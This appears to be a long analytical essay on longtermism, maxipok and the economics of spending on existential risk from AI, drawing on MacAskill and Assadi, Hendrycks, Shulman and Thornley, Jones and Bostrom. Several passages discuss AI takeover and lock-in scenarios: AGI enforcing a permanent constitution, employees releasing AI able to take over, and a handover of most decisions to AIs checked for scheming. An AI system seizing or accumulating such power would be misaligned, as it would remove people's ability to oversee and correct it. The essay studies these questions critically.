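Great wealth might lead our descendants to do good even if they don't become wiser. People run short of useful things to buy for themselves, but someone who wants to help others can always help more. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. Another unit spent on themselves adds about 1/x, while a unit spent on moral causes always adds 0.001, so once x reaches 1,000 they gain more by giving the rest away. With 2,000 units they give half, and with a million they give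 99.9%. If our descendants are immensely rich, they might spend nearly everything on moral causes even if they care about them only weakly.

This argument shows which wishes will control most of the spending, but not whether those wishes are good. MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish wishes can never be fully satisfied either. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies like stamps. Many people might each want to be the richest, a contest with no natural end. Sincere moral wishes can also be mistaken, and the money might then be spent on building temples without limit. The argument doesn't connect being rich with being right about ethics, so I give it little weight as a reason to expect near-best futures.

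Another defence of Dichotomy is that there is a limit to how good things can get, which makes a near-best future easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion happy and free people who have peace, scientific progress and a restored natural environment. Few of us would trade that world for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If that world is already close to the limit, many other surviving societies might be too.

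But the limit has to be in a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, many surviving societies will fall far short of it, and if it is so low that today's world is nearly there, little is left to gain from the long-term future. A limit also makes the right choice today depend on how much good exists elsewhere. If there are many happy alien civilisations, whatever we add brings the universe only slightly closer to the limit, and their existence seems a strange reason for a government to change its plans.

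It is hard to believe that badness has a similar limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could in principle reach about 10^22 star systems. If the good in one solar system is close to the most there can be, while suffering could fill all of them, the worst future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that even a chance of about 1 in 10^22 of the worst future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. The defence of maxipok would then become an argument for extinction. Limiting badness as well would avoid this conclusion, but futures would then fall into three groups, good, empty and terrible, and maxipok does not distinguish the last two because neither is an "OK outcome".

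Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources is vastly better than any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources. If happiness is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that produces as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy. They ask whether the other worthwhile ways people are likely to use resources would produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value. If so, a civilisation that didn't produce valorium would be close to worthless by comparison, however pleasant it was to live in.

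MacAskill and Assadi argue that even if most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, it doesn't follow that most futures will be. Most arrangements of matter are not working cars either, but General Motors still makes cars. The value of the future depends on how people are likely to use resources, and the evidence about that is thin. In one survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure works similarly.

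MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to imagine choosing between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble. The gamble offers a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience any being could have, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best we know. But we may be unable to imagine such an experience. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right because the evidence comes from human brains and the question is about minds we have never encountered.

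### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space and use them differently. If the groups that want to produce valorium hold 30% of the resources, the future will be worth about 30% of the best possible one, assuming the other groups produce little that is good or bad. If they hold 31%, it will be worth slightly more. Individuals may also divide their budgets between themselves and others. MacAskill and Assadi argue that small changes in these shares could therefore change the long-term future without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe. I think this is their best argument against Dichotomy, because it works even if one kind of future is far better than all the rest, though it requires that no single group takes everything.

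Their other general argument is about uncertainty. In the world-government example, suppose someone gives Dichotomy a probability d. If Dichotomy is true, the government gains 0.01 and does no lasting harm, but if it is false, the government loses 0.04. The expected gain is 0.01d − 0.04(1 − d), which is positive only if d is above 80%. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is probably true, but less than 80% likely, should therefore still reject the government.

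This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the best futures would be a thousand times better on Dichotomy, even a small chance that it is true could determine the conclusion. MacAskill and Assadi object that one would then have to consider views on which the best futures are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. They see no reason to become a hundred times less confident at each step, so the most extreme view would always determine the conclusion, which is the problem of fanaticism again.

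### Lock-in that falls short of catastrophe

Wars, dictatorships and changes in moral outlook might leave no trace after a million years, while extinction would be permanent. If so, improving anything other than our chance of survival would matter little for the long-term future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this century may bring lock-in, after which certain values, institutions or power structures become effectively permanent. They consider lock-in at least as likely as extinction.

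They describe two ways it could happen. The first relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. A government could instruct AGI systems to enforce a constitution forever. Human officials die and their successors change their minds, but an AI system can make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and check later versions against the original. The second involves settling space. If a group that holds a star system can defend it even against a much stronger attacker, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely.

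Short-lived power could become permanent in stages. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who can hold power for ten years and uses that time to find a way to hold it for another twenty, by which time AGI makes it possible to rule forever. Events that once would have had temporary effects, such as a large democracy becoming authoritarian, might then have permanent ones.

Nobody has tested these mechanisms over such long periods. Exact copies would preserve the text of a constitution and the enforcer's goals, but the enforcer would still have to apply them to cases its designers never imagined, and the results might drift. The claim that lock-in is as likely as extinction is also a judgement, which MacAskill and Assadi do not derive from data. Their argument does not depend on certainty, though. In the world-government example, a 20% chance that the harm is permanent would make the expected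 loss equal to the gain.

Thorstad's objection about later risks weakens the case for putting either the survival or the quality of the long-term future above present needs, but it does not help to choose between them. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 20% and there are two possible policies. One removes a tenth of that risk, which raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82% and the expected value of the future by 2.5%. The other makes the future permanently 5% better if humanity survives. The second policy is worth twice as much whether later centuries are safe or dangerous, because whatever shortens the future reduces the value of both policies by the same proportion.

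MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the far future to work on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. That threshold is about a hundred times the effect of policy A. They would delay some permanent decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims to resources in space or by making major treaties lapse unless countries renew them. Where lock-in happens anyway, they would try to improve what gets locked in by spreading power over AGI among several countries and companies and by encouraging moral debate beforehand. They justify these measures by the value of the far future, though many of the measures would also appeal to someone who valued people's control over their own lives for its own sake.

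### What defenders of maxipok can say

One answer is that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. A commenter in the forum discussion *Against Maxipok* distinguishes this rule of thumb from "strong maxipok", the claim that almost everyone who impartially tries to bring about the best results should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. On this reading, MacAskill and Assadi have mostly refuted the strong version.

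I think this is fair, but it matters which version people use in practice. A rule that fails in one imaginary case can still be the best rule available. Replacing it requires an alternative that people can follow, and maxipok was supposed to avoid the difficult task of comparing the value of whole civilisations. But anyone who uses maxipok to rank AI safety above all other long-term work needs the strong version. A rule of thumb cannot justify refusing to consider a world government's effect on freedom.

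Preventing extinction also has a political advantage, because people with very different values can support it. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) invited questions for an online debate, and one of its examples was whether any way of improving the future has equally wide moral support. Promoting "better values" doesn't seem to, since a socialist and a libertarian will disagree about which values are better. Delaying lock-in might have wider support, because each side would probably rather leave the matter open than see the other side settle it permanently.

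It is also not always clear which policies reduce existential risk. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, complained that we don't know whether to slow AI development or to continue and hope to make AI safe before less careful people build a dangerous system. This is a difficulty for maxipok, but improving the values of a distant civilisation is no easier, since a treaty that looks wise today might give power to the wrong people in a century.

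Defenders can also say that the worst kinds of lock-in are existential catastrophes. Bostrom's definition covers a permanent worldwide tyranny, so preventing one is already a priority under maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi agree, so their example uses a harm of only 5%, which is too small to count as a drastic loss of potential. If defenders widened the definition to include harms of that size, a future that is 5% worse would count the same as extinction under maxipok.

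Any cut-off has a similar problem. Suppose a lock-in counts as existential only if it destroys at least half of the future's value. One policy carries a 40% chance of a lock-in that destroys 45% of that value, and another carries a 5% chance of extinction. The first has an expected loss of 18% and the second 5%, but the first is better under maxipok because it carries no risk of existential catastrophe.

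Widening the definition can also shift the focus of existential risk from extinction to moral error. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that humanity will lose more expected value through moral errors than through extinction. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* (2026), he gives factory farming as an example of extreme suffering in a wealthy society, and fears that people might treat conscious AI systems just as badly. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he guesses that a future like the present, which follows no particular moral theory, would have less than a tenth of the value of one that followed a compromise among reasonable theories. He thinks the compromise would in turn have less than a tenth of the value of the ideal.

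On those guesses, an ordinary future run by humans would achieve less than 1% of what is possible. It would fit one of Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe, in which humanity develops its technology fully but wastes nearly all of its potential. The maxipok rule would still hold, but following it would mean trying to bring about the ideal future, and a free and prosperous civilisation would count as a disaster. Few people who want governments to prevent existential risk from AI have that in mind.

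Some longtermists have moved towards MacAskill and Assadi's concerns. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift over several years towards AI risks other than extinction. She suggests that people may be responding to the speed of AI progress, worries about American government, and a sense that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is more promising than it was. She also finds social explanations plausible and is unsure how much the shift should change anyone's mind.

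### Whose survival counts

So far "survival" could have meant the survival of biological humans or of a civilisation that originated with them. If extinction were the only event with permanent effects, MacAskill and Assadi say, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that such a civilisation survives. That rule would give no reason to work on AI alignment, because AI systems that killed everyone could carry on the civilisation themselves. A participant in the 2025 debate's *Discussion Thread* objected that, under a footnote to the motion, AI wiping out biological humans would not count as extinction if the AI continued to exist.

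In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, argues against total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. Suppose AI systems are sentient, can feel far more pleasure than people from the same energy, and can exist in far greater numbers. A total utilitarian would then see good reason to give them nearly everything, even if nothing remained for humans. A forum essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, makes a related point while working within the theory. On a standard total utilitarian view, it isn't very important in itself whether AIs share human preferences, provided that they matter morally and get what they want.

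According to Hendrycks, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes separated "x-risk", the risk to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. If humans died out and happy AIs inherited the universe, humans would lose everything, but this would hardly count as an existential catastrophe in the first sense. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians at AI companies might accept that risk. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge, and some employees then releasing AI systems able to take over because they think the public's decision sacrifices too much future happiness.

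The evidence that anyone would do this is weak. Hendrycks names several people at AI companies with connections to effective altruism, but he grants that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. He also cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Even if that guess is right, being comfortable with extinction does not imply a willingness to sabotage a democratic decision.

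Hendrycks also criticises a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that considers a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. He says this leaves humans in "a terrarium". But the human share could be large in absolute terms. If the resources include all 10^22 star systems within reach, humans would get 10^18 of them, or about 125 million for each person now alive. A better reason to worry is that humans might have no way to enforce the bargain.

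In the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one reader sympathetic to effective altruism replied that the movement is almost obsessively concerned about human extinction. A utilitarian, the reader noted, can want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs might have no well-being, or might suffer. Another sympathetic reader argued that the hope of happy successors is no reason to hurry, since an AI with the wrong goals would pursue those goals and not anyone's well-being. That seems right, but it makes the case for human survival depend on uncertain facts about AI minds. If those facts turned out the other way, the utilitarian's reason for protecting humanity might disappear.

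One reader in the thread also challenged Hendrycks's method, complaining that he treats impartiality as wrong because it leads to a conclusion people dislike. The reader pointed out that slave owners would have disliked the conclusions of impartiality too. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that gives each person's well-being more weight the more closely one is connected to them. Another participant replied that the paper on Eigenism gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. However, Hendrycks doesn't need Eigenism to defend human survival. He could argue that people have a right not to be replaced, or that a small group should not gamble with everyone's lives, and neither argument requires believing that strangers matter less than pets.

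Some people who would accept the end of *Homo sapiens* do not want AI to replace it. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that the label obscures those who want their successors to be transformed humans, such as people who have merged with machines. Under Bostrom's definition, such a change would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Someone who wants to remain an ordinary human might disagree, especially if the change were not voluntary.

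Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, defended a handover of power to AI before Hendrycks's essay, which quotes him. He proposes giving most important decisions to AI systems that reflect on ethics and revise their values, but only with strong evidence that they aren't scheming and after they have made good decisions on smaller matters. To address the worry that people would lose political power, he suggests that humans could keep control of nearby resources. He also argues that the alternative might deny rights to far more digital minds than there are people. But he expects political rights for AIs to lead eventually to AIs making nearly all decisions, because there would be so many of them. If he is right, people who regretted the change could not vote to undo it.

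Bostrom's reasoning about delay implies that a utilitarian has little reason to rush a handover to AIs and could wait a century to learn whether they are conscious and trustworthy. Bentham's Bulldog is wary of short-term measures against a handover because they might make it less likely ever to happen. But a handover to the wrong AI systems could also be permanent, and humans might not be around afterward to correct the mistake.

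## The argument from the interests of people alive today

People who give little thought to the far future still don't want to die in a catastrophe. Some philosophers and economists think this wish alone justifies spending far more on existential risk than governments do now. Their argument counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future lives or on whether maxipok is correct. It relies on a method that governments already use for road safety and air pollution.

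### The price of a small risk

To judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, an agency needs to put a monetary value on the deaths the rule would prevent. It usually uses the value of a statistical life, the sum a government assigns to preventing one expected death. Economists estimate this sum from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Some ask people directly, while others look at spending on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or at the extra wages employers have to offer for dangerous work.

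Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average this would prevent one death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. This figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten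 years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. All of these inputs are judgements, and their reliability is a separate question.

Shulman and Thornley then list measures that the United States could take and estimate that together they would cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people would kill at least five in nine Americans, if the risk is the same everywhere. The cut therefore lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.

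Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the low end of the range the US Department of Transportation used in 2021. The benefit arrives over a decade, so Shulman and Thornley discount it at 7% a year for the full ten years, which reduces it to $646 billion. The package would cost less than $400 billion. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share of the benefit, about $517 billion, still exceeds the cost.

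The weak point is the estimate that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On the cautious assumptions above, the package would not pay for itself if the true cut were less than about 0.06 points. With the Department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, it would pay for itself at 0.025 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is closer to the truth, and on that estimate the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

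### How little of the money is for AI

The package covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Shulman and Thornley price items totalling about $320 billion over ten years. Around $300 billion of that is for biological threats, mainly vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Measures against nuclear war would cost up to $10 billion. AI safety research and governance would also cost up to $10 billion, about 3% of the total.

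Most of the package can be justified without counting the risk of extinction. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. At that cost, Shulman and Thornley calculate, it would be worth spending $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points, and their pandemic measures cost slightly less than that. So the $400 billion is not the amount that cost-benefit analysis supports spending on AI.

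The AI measures are worth their cost even when considered on their own, though. If a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion on AI pays for itself if it cuts the ten-year risk by about 1 in 65,000. Anyone who thinks there is a real danger of AI killing billions, and that research can reduce it, will probably accept that $10 billion could achieve this. The argument for a modest AI programme is therefore strong, but it doesn't show how large the programme should be.

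### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley believe the argument from future generations would require too much sacrifice for a democracy to adopt it. Policy A, which cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, saves 3,300 American lives in expectation, worth about $23 billion at $7 million each. If the government also counted the future people in Bostrom's most cautious estimate, the benefit would rise to $700,000 trillion. That is thousands of times what the world produces in a year, so the argument implies that the government should pay almost any price it can afford for policy A.

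Shulman and Thornley say a government that followed the longtermist argument might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a slight risk, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Most citizens care only somewhat about whether future generations exist, and they would vote the government out. Shulman and Thornley say the argument "overshoots" because it implies that governments should do almost nothing except address catastrophes, while the people who make it usually want governments to do more about them.

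This is an objection to using the argument as public policy. It doesn't refute the premise that the loss of future generations would be enormous, since a majority can be wrong about morality. But Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists have a moral reason for restraint, because they owe respect to their fellow citizens' preferences. They want longtermists to commit, both privately and publicly, to cost-benefit policy in politics. Otherwise, they warn, people may reasonably fear that longtermists with poorly supervised power would burden the present generation for the benefit of future ones.

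### Whether cost-benefit policy would leave much risk behind

Shulman and Thornley claim that longtermists would give up little by this compromise, because a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would cut existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist policy. One reason is that the most promising measures, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, already pass a cost-benefit test. Another is that each measure reduces the benefit of adding the next. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 more.

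The reasoning is persuasive for pandemics, where many of the useful measures are fairly cheap. For AI, its strength depends on whether the most effective measures are also cheap. As an invented example, suppose the risk from AI is 10%, research removes a quarter of it, and only a long and costly international halt to development would remove most of the rest. If the halt fails the cost-benefit test, the compromise leaves a risk of 7.5%, while a strong longtermist policy might leave 2%. Shulman and Thornley count very cautious regulation of new technology among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy, but they don't estimate how much risk would remain without it.

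By the same estimate of the number of future people, even the 0.25 points in the pathogen example are worth 25 trillion expected lives. A longtermist who accepts the compromise should therefore do so mainly because the stronger policy isn't politically feasible, which is the stronger part of Shulman and Thornley's case.

The value of a statistical life also misses existential catastrophes that do not kill people, because it puts a price only on deaths. The calculation would show no loss if a permanent worldwide tyranny kept its subjects alive, or if people lived comfortably while AI systems made every important decision.

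As a partial remedy, Shulman and Thornley would add what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, as American regulators have sometimes done. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on wheelchair access, for instance, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Shulman and Thornley apply the idea to refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for these refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. Voters could presumably also pay to avoid a permanent tyranny, but the amount would depend on how much they cared, which no one has measured.

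### Jones's estimate for AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) arrives at far larger sums for AI, again without counting future generations. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that period by spending 5% to 10% of their income each year. These figures are for removing the whole risk, so the amount worth spending also depends on how much of the risk money can remove.

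Jones compares this with Covid-19. In response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, people stayed at home and businesses closed, which cost the United States nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP). Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones admits that the comparison has limits, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. Another difference is that people in 2020 knew roughly how staying at home would protect them, whereas nobody knows which purchases would make a superintelligent system safe.

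His model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline case, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best share falls to 7.2%, and if it would remove only a tenth, the best share is zero. The best share is also zero if the initial risk of extinction is 0.1%.

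Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the runs, zero in 33%, and in between in fewer than 2%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose and are not probabilities that spending is justified. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to an interview with Jones by Gilson (2026). Over a decade, that is about 300 times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI.

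Jones's own starting figures suggest that the model's results are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. That spending would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000. The policy would therefore cost about four times what it is worth. Jones probably mixed units in the March 2025 draft, measuring spending against a decade of income but the value of a life in years of consumption. That makes life look ten times as valuable, relative to income, as Jones intends. With matching units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero.

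This doesn't defeat the case for spending 1% of GDP, as one can check without the model. Ten years at that rate would cost about $8,500 per person. Before discounting, this is worth paying if it lowers the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. A serious effort could plausibly achieve that, but a programme a tenth of the size might achieve nearly as much, or the money might mostly raise the salaries of the few people who can do the work. The answer depends on what the spending would achieve, and there is hardly any evidence on that because nobody has tried it on this scale.

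### What people lose by waiting

Safety measures can also delay useful AI, which harms people alive today. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), models how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for AI's benefits. In the simplest version, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% but also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Jones calculates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, around six times what that person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people grow richer. It makes sense to keep the AI running until the ratio reaches ten, because at that point a 1% annual risk of losing everything cancels out a 10% gain in consumption. If the risk were 2% a year, the two would cancel at a ratio of five. The ratio is already above that, so in that case people should never switch the AI on.

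How long it takes to reach ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists represent this by the Greek letter gamma (γ), which also measures aversion to risk. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and the AI should run for 40 years, making people 55 times as rich at a cumulative extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, it should run for about four and a half years, with a risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the accepted risk is 2%.

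In a second version of the model, the risk occurs only once, when people adopt the AI, and AI may also improve medicine. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

| Aversion to risk | AI that runs until the risk outweighs the gain | One-time risk, no effect on lifespans | One-time risk, AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ of about 1 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
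| γ = 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a ceiling on how much consumption can improve a life. Even infinite wealth would then justify an existential risk of only 7.1% if γ is 2, or 2.6% if γ is 3. In the model, the value of a longer life has no such ceiling. If AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and people who would refuse a 5% risk for wealth should accept one of more than 25%. The people most afraid of dying in an AI catastrophe may therefore have a strong reason to want the technology, if they believe it would otherwise protect them from other causes of death.

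Both versions leave out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Jones says delay may be best while the risk is still falling, and his calculations apply once it has stopped falling. He also warns that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would consider extinction much worse, so their limits would be lower than those in the table. According to Stanford GSB's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones cautions that none of the results are predictions or recommendations.

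### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom (2026) also examines how delaying superintelligence would affect people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient would still be in danger without surgery, and about 170,000 people already die every day from causes unrelated to AI.

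Suppose people have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence would give them bodies that stay as healthy as a 20-year-old's. At the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. This threshold is so high mainly because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

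That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it. Bostrom then models safety as improving with time, and finds that some delay is often best. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. It is short when progress is fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting gains little. Discounting future years and aversion to risk usually lengthen it. In many of the models, the best course is to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest during that pause, since researchers will have the actual system to study.

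These models overestimate the harm of a short delay. In them, everyone has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right life expectancy but too many early deaths. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.8% of the world's population, less than a third of the rate in the models. Most people are far from old age, so a wait of two or three years would harm them less than Bostrom's figures imply.

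Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 80 million of the people alive today. At the actual death rate, about that many people die every 15 months, so the cut would justify a delay of roughly that length if superintelligence would prevent every death. If it would prevent only half of them, the cut would justify a delay of two and a half years. Bostrom's 2003 essay, which counted future generations, put the figure at more than 10 million years. Policy A's cut is a thousand times smaller and would justify a delay of only 11 hours if superintelligence prevented every death.

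The calculation depends heavily on medical treatments that nobody has developed. If less capable AI systems could produce the same treatments with no risk of extinction, much of the harm from delaying superintelligence would disappear. Bostrom accepts that a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait. He also lists ways a pause could make matters worse, such as pushing the work towards less careful states or into military programmes.

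Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy, and in the forum discussion of the paper he writes that he wouldn't endorse its exclusive focus on existing people all things considered. One critic in that discussion worried that people would still quote the result loosely as support for acceleration. That seems likely, because a figure like 97% is easy to quote without its assumptions.

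### Large risks and unequal costs

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and the figure may not hold for large ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would have to pay $5 million at the same rate to avoid a 50% chance, and they don't have that much. The amount people can pay per unit of safety therefore falls as the total rises. But if a company wanted to impose the 50% chance on them, they might refuse any sum it offered. The amount people would pay to avoid a risk is close to the amount they would accept to bear it when the risk is tiny, but the two are very different when the risk is large.

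This objection applies less to Shulman and Thornley's package, which would lower an American's chance of death by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, or 1 in 18,000 a year. Ordinary safety decisions involve risks of that size. The package would cost each American about $1,200 and provide a benefit worth nearly $2,000 after discounting. The objection is stronger against Jones's figure of $100,000, which is more than most people could pay in a year. His 2025 model partly allows for this, because in it each further sacrifice of consumption hurts more than the last.

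When a company creates the risk, however, the right measure is how much people would have to be paid to bear it, not how much they would pay to be rid of it, and many might refuse any amount. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should rationally take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity, so sharing safety techniques with them might not reduce the total risk.

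An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In Jones's earlier model, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the owners of AI companies received most of the gains, a worker whose income and health stayed the same would gain nothing and should accept no risk of extinction. But Jones and Bostrom both expect poor people who would share in the benefits to accept more risk than rich people, because poor people have more to gain. Bostrom says the same of the old and the sick. Many 85-year-olds cannot wait ten years for a safer system, as a 30-year-old can. Giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay.

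If a government raised the money through a general tax, people who gain little from AI would have to pay to protect themselves from it. Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. That would put more of the cost on the companies that create the danger. It might also ease what Jones describes to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory keeps racing because its own restraint wouldn't stop the others.

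Despite these objections, there is still a case for spending more on AI safety. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, they estimated that spending on catastrophic risks from AI was under $100 million a year. But they also consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of catastrophe over ten years by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, that cut is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country shouldn't buy it alone, though it could be worthwhile if several countries shared the cost. If they won't, preventing catastrophe no longer takes priority at that price, and the trillion dollars would do more good elsewhere.

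## How much weight uncertain probabilities can bear

Shulman and Thornley's calculation starts from Toby Ord's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and Jones's starts from a one-time risk of 1%. Both numbers are judgements, and other informed people give figures from well under 1% to more than 50%. A safety programme that seems well worth its cost at the top of that range can be a waste of money at the bottom. A government therefore has to work out what such figures are evidence of and which of its decisions depend on them.

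### What each estimate covers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled forecasters debated the century's largest dangers and estimated their probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites its result as roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the estimate of the tournament's AI experts. Its 89 superforecasters, forecasters with better than average records, thought extinction much less likely, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

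AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to nearly 20,000 of them, and about 10% replied. The results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the median probability given for extinction or a similar loss of power had doubled to 10%, from 5% a year earlier. Answers varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 25%.

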